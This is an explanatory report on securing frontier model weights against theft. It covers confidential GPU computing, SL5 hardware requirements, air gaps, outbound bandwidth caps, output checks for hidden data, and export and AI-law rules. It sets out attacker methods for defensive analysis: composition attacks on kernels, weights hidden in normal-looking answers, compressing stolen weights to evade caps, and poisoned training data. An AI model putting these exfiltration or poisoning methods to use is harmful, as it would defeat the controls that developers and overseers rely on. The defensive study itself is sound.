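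| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, July 2026 | One H100 | Mistral-7B, inference | 17.7% |
| Same | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, inference | 21.1% |

The best explanation of the spread comes from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same work on the same machine with confidential mode on and off, and found that the delays came from communication, while the accelerator's arithmetic was hardly any slower.

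One delay occurs whenever the main processor sends the accelerator an instruction, which took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, each step needed about 181 instructions and took 6,358 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 2,644 normally. Most of the penalty in standard software can be avoided by packaging the instructions in advance so that the processor can submit them together. With this change, the confidential version took 2,589 microseconds, compared with 2,500 without encryption, a difference of about 4 percent.

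The other delay comes from encrypting traffic between accelerators. Better packaging doesn't remove it, and it grows with the amount of data the accelerators exchange. This is why MiniMax-M2.7 lost less speed on four accelerators than on eight, and why training, which exchanges a lot of data, lost more than inference.

Other tests fit this pattern. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 percent on H100s, which shrank with more simultaneous requests and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on an H200 running Llama-3.1-8B. The July test also used the H100 but measured a loss of roughly 20 percent, so the software and workload probably matter at least as much as the hardware.

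Loading the weights is also slower, but this hardly matters for a model that runs for hours. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second into each accelerator. At that rate, the hypothetical one-terabyte model from earlier, split across eight accelerators, would load in about 13 seconds.

The lowest figures warrant caution. Both researchers work for a company called Confidential.ai, they used a single server, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. They also didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle, so the result is most relevant to a model that fits on one machine.

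If confidential computing reduces throughput by 3 percent, an operator needs about 3 percent more accelerators to serve the same demand, compared with 25 percent more if it reduces throughput by 20 percent. For inference, a developer that can tune its own software should be able to keep the loss much closer to 3 percent, so speed is a weak reason to reject confidential computing.

### What SL5 would require of the chips

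Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. The accelerator must block the host (the server's main processor and its software) from reading protected memory, and must control that setting itself. It must block the host's access before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting its results before restoring that access.

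The links between accelerators must carry only encrypted data. Otherwise someone could read weights or users' conversations from the wires when a model is spread over several chips. Before exchanging data, the accelerators must authenticate one another without relying on the host. Each has a permanent identity key, set during manufacture, in storage that the host can't access.

Tamper protection has to cover every part of the accelerator that holds readable data, including the cores that do the arithmetic. Protecting only the small component that stores the keys would leave the weights exposed. The draft lets the developer choose the mechanism. One option is for the chip to erase sensitive data when it detects tampering.

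Finally, the accelerator may run only signed code, including its firmware and each of the kernels, the small programs that make up a model's computation. Signing each kernel separately isn't enough, because an attacker might combine harmless ones, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. Suppose one approved kernel copies a block of numbers to another part of memory, and a second sends a block out as its result. A compromised host that could choose the kernels' order and the memory addresses might use them to send out the weights.

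In March 2026 they reported that commercial accelerators did not meet all of these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have a confidential mode, but their memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave in the server's main processor. An attacker who broke that enclave could undermine the accelerator's protection. The developer therefore also has to rely on the main processor, another complex chip that often comes from a different manufacturer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, has noted the same trend across the field. Early systems could largely leave the cloud company out of attestation, but in newer ones the evidence may come from processors, accelerators, firmware and components that the cloud company supplies.

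The other gap is that the threat models for commercial confidential computing exclude physical attacks, so manufacturers don't promise that their products will withstand someone with laboratory tools and access to the machine. RAND's conditions for using confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 include protection against such attacks. Current products also have no mechanism to prevent composition attacks.

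### Checking the chips themselves

All of these features are reliable only if nobody tampered with the chip before it left the factory. An attacker who can alter the design or the manufacturing process could add a backdoor that bypasses them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want chip makers to use anti-tamper techniques from the design stage onwards. A developer would keep a list of suppliers ranked by risk, assess them continuously, and use contracts to extend its requirements to their subcontractors. It would also buy from several suppliers where the market allows.

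The acceptance tests on a sample of accelerators check that the security features work. Testers try to read protected memory from the host, confirm that the attestation is valid, and see whether the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a faulty or counterfeit chip. They would probably miss a well-made backdoor, since its designer would leave the visible features working.

Private companies can use the US government's programme of trusted chip suppliers only if they are working on a government contract. Even with a genuine chip, attestation depends on the manufacturer keeping its secrets safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who stole the keys behind the signatures could forge attestations, and the key management service would then release the weights key to a fake enclave.

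### Better hardware

One proposed remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the need to trust the main processor. The accelerator controls its own memory isolation, and its firmware checks that kernels run in an approved order. Thiergart and colleagues consider it promising because it addresses both the dependence on the processor and composition attacks. But they list whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for SL5 as an open question. They are also unsure whether checking kernel order is practical for training and research, where the work changes often.

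A developer could deal with composition attacks sooner by merging many small kernels into a few large ones and verifying that these can't leak data, alone or together. This requires no help from the chip maker, but it makes the developer's software harder to write and doesn't reduce the dependence on the main processor.

Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious remedy, the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. Today's accelerators are general-purpose machines that run many layers of software, and a flaw in any of dozens of components might expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would accept an input, run the model and return an output.

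The device would store the weights in memory that it can write only once. Inputs and intermediate results would go in a separate area, and fixed pathways would keep weight data out of it. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip attempted an invalid operation. The simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible. Such a proof is probably impractical for a commercial GPU, which has billions of transistors.

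Banks and governments already use hardware security modules to guard encryption keys, but those devices contain fairly simple chips. Putting the equivalent of a full GPU inside a tamper-resistant case is much harder. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance that can withstand states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. They think the complete module is likely several years from production. They suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent.

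Even a perfect module would have to answer queries, and an attacker can use many answers to train an imitation of the model. Gekker and colleagues call for an interface that limits how much each answer reveals, for example by withholding the model's reasoning and its exact probabilities. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a module that guards keys can safely offer, but no comparable research exists for AI inference.

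| Remedy | What it would fix | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Merged and verified kernels | Composition attacks | Needs no new chips, but its feasibility for real workloads is an open question |
| Ascend-CC | Dependence on the main processor, and composition attacks | Research design from 2024 |
| Secure weight module | Both of these, and physical attack | Several years from production |

### When sealing could replace a dedicated server

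A dedicated server and a sealed one both protect the weights from another tenant's software, so a rule could reasonably accept either against that threat. The choice makes little difference while a frontier model is running. In the earlier example, one instance of a one-terabyte model takes up all eight accelerators it runs on, so no other tenant could use them at the same time. The choice matters when demand falls, because a cloud company could clear a sealed machine and rent it to someone else overnight, whereas a strict dedicated-server rule would leave it idle and lose the company that income. Before the rented machine ran the model again, the attestation would have to cover the firmware of every important component, in case the last tenant had altered it.

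Unlike a dedicated server, confidential computing also protects against the operator. A cloud company's administrator may be able to read a machine's memory even if it has only one tenant, so a developer that rents dedicated servers has good reason to want confidential computing as well.

Sealing could replace a dedicated-server rule where the likely attackers are criminals or curious administrators working remotely, which roughly corresponds to SL3. Someone the developer trusts would still have to guard the hardware, and the developer would have to keep control of the key management service. Under those conditions, sealed machines in a shared cluster might be safer than unsealed dedicated machines.

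With today's chips, confidential computing could not replace the rule at SL4 or SL5. A state can recruit a technician or tamper with a delivery, and commercial confidential computing does not guarantee protection against either. The state may also know of an unpublished flaw in the enclave. For SL5, RAND recommends a full-time team of experts to look for such flaws, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

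The physical attack that Shah and Feldman describe also works against a dedicated server in a shared hall. Stopping it requires a dedicated room or building with vetted staff, so Thiergart and colleagues require both a guarded site and sealed chips. A working secure weight module would be the first good reason to relax the site requirement, because a developer could then place its weights in a building it doesn't fully control.

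## Air gaps, one-way links and limits on outgoing data

Even in a guarded building with sealed chips, an attacker who takes over a server remotely can try to send the weights out through the cable that carries the model's answers to users. A developer can close this route with an air gap, meaning that no network connects the protected system to the outside world, or keep the connection and limit how much data leaves through it.

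### Using the size of the weights

A model's weights are far larger than its answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) counts each token of text as at most 17 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens is at most 17,000 bits. The hypothetical one-terabyte model from earlier is 8 trillion bits, about 470 million times as large. A connection can therefore be fast enough for a lot of useful work and still take months or years to carry the weights.

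An outbound bandwidth limit is a cap on how many bits per second may leave the protected system, whatever they contain. Rinberg and colleagues explain that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, no matter how they broke in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea of using upload limits in this way to Greenblatt, who proposed it in 2024. The calculation is simple:

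minimum theft time = size of the weights / outbound rate

At 1 megabit per second, 8 trillion bits take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 kilobits per second they take about 2.5 years. These are minimum times because they assume the thief uses the whole connection. A thief who wants to stay hidden must leave most of the capacity to legitimate users, so the theft would take longer.

A cap on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the attack. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, because an attacker who controls the servers could turn off a limit set in software. But the cap only covers the connections it is installed on. A hidden radio transmitter or a drive in someone's pocket bypasses it, so the building rules are still necessary.

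Caps at different sites also add up. A thief who has broken into ten sites running the same model can take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

How long defences need to make a theft take depends on how quickly the developer would notice it and how long the model stays worth stealing. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that lasts *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 1 percent, chosen here for illustration, a 93-day theft succeeds 39 percent of the time and a 2.5-year theft about once in 11,000 attempts.

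The second figure is probably too optimistic. An attacker who has avoided detection for a month may have found a method that the monitoring can't pick up, which would lower the daily chance of catching them. 93 days looks too short for SL5 attackers, who may go unnoticed for years.

### Enclaves inside an air gap

The SL5 Task Force's draft combines an air gap with a limit on outgoing data. Its outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. The developer trains, studies and uses its protected models there. The network can include several sites, and traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices in a row. These come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

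The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights, for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings. Less capable models and most other research software stay outside. Staff can send code and questions into an enclave and get answers back, and the hardware cap applies to everything that comes out. The draft describes the enclaves as air-gapped too, but it uses the term loosely, because data crosses their boundary.

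An enclave runs only tested and signed code, so researchers effectively can't code interactively there by typing a command, looking at the result and typing another. To examine the weights, they have to write a program elsewhere, get it approved and wait for the output. When AI models run their own research experiments, they do so in confined environments in the outer network.

Thiergart and colleagues would have each company set its own cap, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that theft would take unacceptably long. This makes sense for a draft that has to cover models of different sizes. But two companies could both claim to comply with caps that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the draft gives inspectors no figure to check them against.

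The cap is less restrictive if less data has to leave the enclave. The draft suggests deleting a model's intermediate reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer, before the answer crosses the boundary. It also suggests putting systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave. A protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for weaker models in the outer network to carry out.

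The air gap has a bigger drawback, since a model inside it can't serve customers over the internet. Under the draft, the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible components. The research-focused company the task force has in mind could accept this, but a company that earns most of its money by selling access to its best model probably could not.

An air gap also doesn't keep out harmful data. AI developers constantly need new training data from outside, and an attacker can plant material in it that corrupts a model or manipulates its behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues require incoming data to be held in an isolated staging area for automated screening and human review. They acknowledge that even the best available methods can't reliably catch what a sophisticated attacker has planted.

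### Training across several sites

A developer may want to train one model at several data centres because no single site has enough power or accelerators. The sites then have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that each site calculates from its share of the training data. A full set of gradients contains about as many numbers as the model has weights.

The draft requires each Weight Enclave to stay within one facility and prohibits any network from directly connecting two enclaves. Transfers too large for the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that a courier carries between sites.

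Drives can move a lot of data, but each delivery is slow. If a courier takes eight hours to deliver one terabyte, the average rate is 278 megabits per second, far above the caps in the examples. Sending the same terabyte over a link capped at 1 megabit per second would take 93 days. But in ordinary training the sites exchange gradients at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites could have completed 2,880 steps while waiting for a single delivery.

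Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule. The one alternative they mention, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on storage drives. This approach would differ substantially from current practice.

A looser cap would not solve the problem, because any cap that offers real protection against theft will be far too tight for sites to train together in the usual way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limiting bandwidth between groups of chips to prevent distributed training, and suggests that a delay of 10 hours per exchange might be enough. A cap that let a thief take the weights in 10 hours would be useless for security, so a useful one would have to be much tighter.

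The rule may still change, because the task force lists as an open question whether long-distance links can be made secure against states, even with several encryption devices in series. If they can, the task force would have less reason to insist on drives. Drives are also risky, because each one carries a complete copy of the weights out of the enclave, and the copy's safety then depends on the encryption key and the people handling the drive.

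Running a finished model at several sites is much easier. Each model has to be delivered to a site only once, and the copies don't need to exchange anything after that. The burden therefore falls mainly on training, which favours developers that can fit a whole training run into one very large site.

### A site that only runs finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, avoids the training problem by describing a site that receives a trained model and only runs it. The site has no researchers who need to inspect the weights and little reason to change its software.

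The first of the design's three main elements is strict partitioning, which divides the system so that an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't automatically reach the rest.

Data diodes let data flow in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, so no software command can reverse it. However, the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived or ask for it again.

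A model has to receive questions and return answers, so a site built this way would need one-way paths both in and out. The inward path couldn't carry weights out, and the outward path couldn't carry an attacker's commands in. But a diode doesn't limit how much data flows in the permitted direction, so the outward path would still need a cap on volume, a check on its contents, or both.

RAND also calls for formally verified protocols to govern what passes between the partitions. In formal verification, engineers specify exactly what a component must do and prove mathematically that the design does it. Testing shows only that the component worked in the cases tried. Such proofs get much harder as a system grows, which is a good reason for RAND's emphasis on minimal, purpose-built features down to the circuits.

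Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar conclusions in slides for an MIT workshop in March. They wanted to secure an AI data centre against a state. They started from the losses that the owner could not accept, worked out which constraints would prevent them, and aggressively removed every step and feature the site didn't need. They settled on these design choices:

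- The service may be intermittent, and users must tolerate delays.
- The software is fixed and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-built for this one purpose.
- Few physical items may enter, and few people work on site.

Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". The slides don't mention the RAND report, but Comer gives a RAND email address and the choices in the two documents match closely. The slides may well come from an earlier stage of the same project, though this is unconfirmed. They are stricter about networking, which they rule out, whereas the RAND report describes connectivity as limited.

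An intermittent service would suit an analyst who submits a batch of documents in the evening and reads the results the next day. It would be a poor fit for a chat assistant, and worse for an agent that must wait for a reply after each of hundreds of steps.

| | SL5 Task Force draft | RAND's inference site |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
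| Outside connections | None, but encrypted links may join the developer's own sites | Limited |
| Main control on outgoing data | Hardware cap, at a rate the developer chooses | Data diodes and verified protocols |
| Software changes | Possible after testing and signing | None in normal operation |
| What the developer gives up | Internet customers, interactive work on the weights, ordinary training across sites | Training, frequent updates, most commercial uses |

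The draft's design lets an AI company keep doing research, but that requires more software, more staff and frequent changes, all of which give attackers more opportunities. The cap on outgoing data is there because some attacks will probably succeed. RAND's site does much less, so engineers have a better chance of checking all of it. RAND's design is better suited to a government that wants to run a finished model on sensitive work, but it would be of little use to a company developing the next model.

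### What Anthropic has introduced

Anthropic began limiting outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection in its safety policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is outgoing traffic), which were among more than 100 new security controls. Most of the measures the report highlights followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic considered the bandwidth controls more experimental.

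The controls restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic said that introducing the controls had forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and how, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

In May 2025, Anthropic did not yet intend its limits to provide the full protection of a tight cap. It expected to lower outgoing data rates enough "over time" that even an attacker who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, and that bandwidth controls were a step in that direction.

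ASL-3 is also much less ambitious than SL5. It covers criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders, but neither states that specifically target the company nor employees recruited by a state.

The current strength of these controls is hard to judge. The 2025 announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Keri Warr of Anthropic has since co-written research on compressing a model's answers and on checking them for hidden data, which suggests that the company remains interested. But these papers report experiments, so they are weak evidence about the limits in force in Anthropic's own data centres.

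### Making the answers smaller

A company that serves customers can't simply set a very low cap on outgoing data, because the cap also limits how many conversations and agents the site can serve. Text compresses very well, so compressing the answers lets the site serve more of them under the same cap.

Rinberg and colleagues placed the same small language model at both ends of the connection. The model predicts each token, so the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the prediction. In tests on real chat conversations, this reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size, and to 9 percent with versions of the small model tuned to particular topics. On competition maths problems, having the large model rewrite its solutions more briefly before compression reduced them to 3 to 4 percent.

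If a developer could compress all its traffic to 9 percent of its original size, it could lower the cap by a factor of 11 without serving fewer people. In the earlier example, the minimum theft time would rise from 93 days to 2.8 years. But the machines that compress and decompress the data must make exactly the same predictions, because small numerical differences between them can make a message impossible to decode.

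Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which the strong model sends only yes-or-no replies. A weaker model outside the secure zone drafts an answer, asks the strong model questions about it, and revises it using the replies. Ten replies take up ten bits. Of the problems that the weaker model had got wrong and a stronger one could solve, the weaker model then corrected 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

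These results are less impressive than they sound, because much of the improvement came from the questioning itself. On school maths problems, the weaker model corrected 19 percent when it answered its own questions and 23 percent when the strong model answered them. The strong model was also given the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use. Ordinary compression is therefore the more practical of the two for now.

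### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who has taken over a server might hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. A cap on outgoing data limits how fast the weights can leave this way but doesn't reveal the theft. The developer can look for hidden data by rerunning the requests on a trusted machine and comparing the answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for such checks and tests it on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The researchers report strong protection at little additional cost. Even without tampering, two machines don't always produce identical answers, because of small differences in their arithmetic, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would soon become useless.

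*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) deals with this by collecting evidence over many answers. The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a preset level, however long monitoring continues. It depends on the system behaving as it did during calibration, so changes in the software or the kind of requests may require recalibration.

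On all four models tested, the method quickly caught attackers who knew little about the system. Better-informed attackers sometimes escaped detection for all 250 answers in the test, but to do so they could send only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can limit the hidden channel but not remove it, because a model has to produce answers.

A cap combined with output checking is much stronger than either alone. For example, a cap of 1 megabit per second allows about 59,000 uncompressed tokens per second at 17 bits each. If a thief could hide only 0.03 bits in each token, he would extract less than 1,800 bits per second and need more than 140 years to steal the one-terabyte model. This assumes that the checks cover all outgoing traffic and that results from small models carry over to frontier ones. The trusted machine also needs its own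 copy of the weights, which the developer must protect too.

### Where the cap fails

The theft-time formula uses the file size, but a thief may not need the whole file. A thief can compress the model much further than its developer, who needs it to run efficiently, and then repair the damage with more training.

Brown and colleagues shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold, to little more than one bit per weight. After they retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training used, its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. They claim that compression of up to 100-fold is possible and could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days.

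The evidence is weaker for large models and the highest compression. For a 70-billion-weight model, Brown and colleagues rely on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which does not show that the model would still work well. The 16-fold figure also starts from 16 bits per weight. The hypothetical one-terabyte model already uses 8, so reducing it to one bit per weight would make it 8 times smaller. The table shows the effect, calculated by simple division.

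| Outbound cap (bits per second) | Minimum theft time at 8 bits per weight | At 1 bit per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 million | 9 days | 28 hours |
| 1 million | 93 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2.5 years | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 25 years | 3 years |

A cautious developer would plan for the last column. For theft to take 2.5 years even at one bit per weight, the cap would have to be about 12,500 bits per second, an eighth of what the full file size suggests. Future compression methods could require an even lower cap. Brown and colleagues also studied ways to make weights harder to compress, but favoured adding a hidden watermark. A watermark is cheap and helps to trace a stolen copy, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

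A second problem is that useful output may grow. Brown and colleagues model users who receive ten pages of text a day, and others who also receive images, half an hour of speech or live video. At six bytes a word, ten 500-word pages come to 240,000 bits. Half an hour of speech at 24,000 bits per second comes to 43 million bits, about 180 times as much. A cap high enough for a voice or video service could allow the weights to be stolen quickly. The SL5 draft assumes that a model is substantially larger than the output that has to leave, and requires other controls where this is not true.

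A thief may want something other than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them to train an imitation. A cap on outgoing data is designed to let those outputs through. It also doesn't protect encryption keys and research ideas, which take up very little data. In the SL5 draft, the outer air gap helps keep such small secrets from leaving over a network. A commercial service that keeps the cap but connects to the internet loses that protection.

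## Who could make secure hosting compulsory

The designs described so far are voluntary. The US government came closest to a mandate with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the rule, which would have required companies that stored frontier weights in much of the world to keep them on machines that no other organisation used. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

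### Which weights the rule covered

The rule applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. BIS chose this measure because a model's performance tends to rise with the computation used to train it, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The rule covered American models and models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US export controls.

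Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, because an adversary would have no reason to steal them. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

Because this was an export rule, a developer needed no licence to keep its weights in the United States. BIS listed 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. A company based in the US or one of these places could store weights in most other countries if the site met BIS's security conditions, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies based anywhere else needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

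BIS placed no new limits on using a model over the internet. A customer in Brazil could send questions to a model in Virginia, but a Brazilian company could not normally hold the weights in its own data centre.

The rule also limited where a US company could put its chips if it wanted a single authorisation for data centres around the world. The company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the US. It could place at most 25 percent outside the US and the partner countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

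### What a site would have had to do

The security conditions were in a supplement to the export regulations. BIS required a data centre to:

- meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, and nine further controls from NIST's catalogue
- obtain a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every year
- have no windows in server areas, and have either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time
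- use hardware and software that detect and defeat tampering, and plan how to stop anyone from seizing the chips
- vet everyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

This falls well short of SL5. BIS borrowed three sections of the US military's design criteria for SCIFs but did not require a complete SCIF, and it let sites stay connected to the internet. BIS was stricter on certification than the SL5 Task Force, whose draft lets a company certify itself.

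The clause on separate machines required operators to store the weights on "dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations", which in effect meant a dedicated server. BIS made no exception for confidential computing, so a server shared by several tenants would have broken the rule even if confidential computing kept the weights safe.

The wording also left some doubt about what counted as storage. It clearly covered the drive that holds the file, but perhaps not an accelerator that holds a copy only while the model runs. If accelerators were not covered, an operator could have kept the file on a dedicated drive and run the model on machines that it also rented to others. BIS also did not specify whether a cloud company could wipe a machine and give it to another customer overnight. On the strictest reading, a machine would have had to serve one organisation permanently.

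BIS also regulated outgoing data. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out the output rate the interface legitimately needed and enforce it as a limit. If someone could still extract the weights within six months under that limit, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API, a software interface that accepts specified requests, such as a question for the model.

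For the hypothetical one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about 500,000 bits per second, or about 30,000 uncompressed tokens per second at 17 bits each. A popular service could easily exceed that and would have to use the narrow API, which is how developers already serve most customers. If a thief could compress the model to one bit per weight, the threshold would drop to about 63,000 bits per second. BIS did not specify whether to use the model's original or compressed size.

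The test was weaker than the fixed cap in the SL5 draft, because an interface that exceeded the threshold faced stricter rules but could keep running. The test also applied to each interface separately. If ten interfaces would each take seven months to carry the weights out, none would face the stricter rules, but a thief who used all ten at once could finish in three weeks.

BIS had strong enforcement powers. It could audit sites, inspect five years of records, and withdraw a company's authorisation to receive advanced chips, in one country or worldwide, if the company broke the conditions.

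### How BIS dropped the rule

Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, and the security conditions in January 2026. Shortly before the May date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The new administration argued that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, who headed BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

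The text stayed in the regulations because BIS had not published the formal notice needed to remove it, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explained. The clause on dedicated devices was still there in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a privately published copy of the regulations. The US had a dedicated-server rule for more than a year but nobody enforced it, so the episode gives no evidence of how well the conditions would have worked or what they would have cost.

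BIS (2026) released a new rule on remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including the programme for approved data centres that contained the security conditions.

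The new rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another embargoed country. A chip rated at 4,800 units meets one of the thresholds at which US controls begin, and 2,500 such chips add up to 12 million units. Far fewer of the most powerful chips would reach the same total.

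These controls don't replace the old conditions on weights. A data centre that rents only to American companies could satisfy the limit on Chinese customers and still protect its tenants' weights poorly.

BIS could still attach security conditions to individual licences. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so BIS could set terms for data centres there. But recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if they report monthly, and they are probably the companies most likely to hold American frontier weights in those countries.

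The rule does show that export controls can apply to hardware after it has left the country. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator may need authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts using them to serve a restricted customer. BIS could in principle set similar continuing conditions on security.

BIS's legal power to do this is less certain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill that would have extended its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed the bill. A rule on sending weights abroad should be easier to defend, because a file that crosses a border is more obviously an export.

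### Duties under EU and state law

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a general legal duty to protect weights. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The duty covers the building, but the Act doesn't define "adequate" or prescribe any kind of building or server.

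The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Each company sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, so a company could sign the code without promising to stop a leading intelligence service. The code lists measures such as a register of every device and location that holds weights, limits on physical access to data centres, and confidential computing where appropriate. A company may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

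The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the same month, it requested information on security practices. These requests could show how widely practices differ, but they don't set a minimum standard.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and sets no minimum level of security. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It must follow that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

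SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign government could go unreported under that provision. IAPS raised the same concern about US rules in general, noting that OpenAI had not notified the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because the company judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS wanted the federal rules on reporting cyber incidents to cover AI data centres.

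New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write for themselves. It doesn't specify what kind of building or server they must use.

### What the developers promise

These laws make the companies' own promises more important, because California can enforce what a company has published. The promises differ in how specific they are and in what happens if the company doesn't keep them.

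Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to match security levels to a model's capabilities. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It sets no fixed penalty for missing these levels. Google DeepMind also argues that one company's security measures are much less valuable unless its rivals adopt similar ones.

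OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) requires stronger security controls before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused the internal work on its Astra model that did not meet its strengthened controls, so the framework has had some effect.

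Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The 2025 versions had required protection against states stealing model weights, but only once a model could dramatically speed up AI research. The protections Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 belonged to a lower tier, which did not cover states that specifically target the company.

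None of these versions commits its developer to SL5. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so California can hold a company to a security promise only until the company withdraws it.

### A standard that a law could cite

If a law required only "adequate" security, inspectors would need a more precise standard to check a site against. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It proposed that NIST write one in phases, starting with today's best practice and working up to defences against attacks by states. Governments could then cite the standard in contracts and export approvals.

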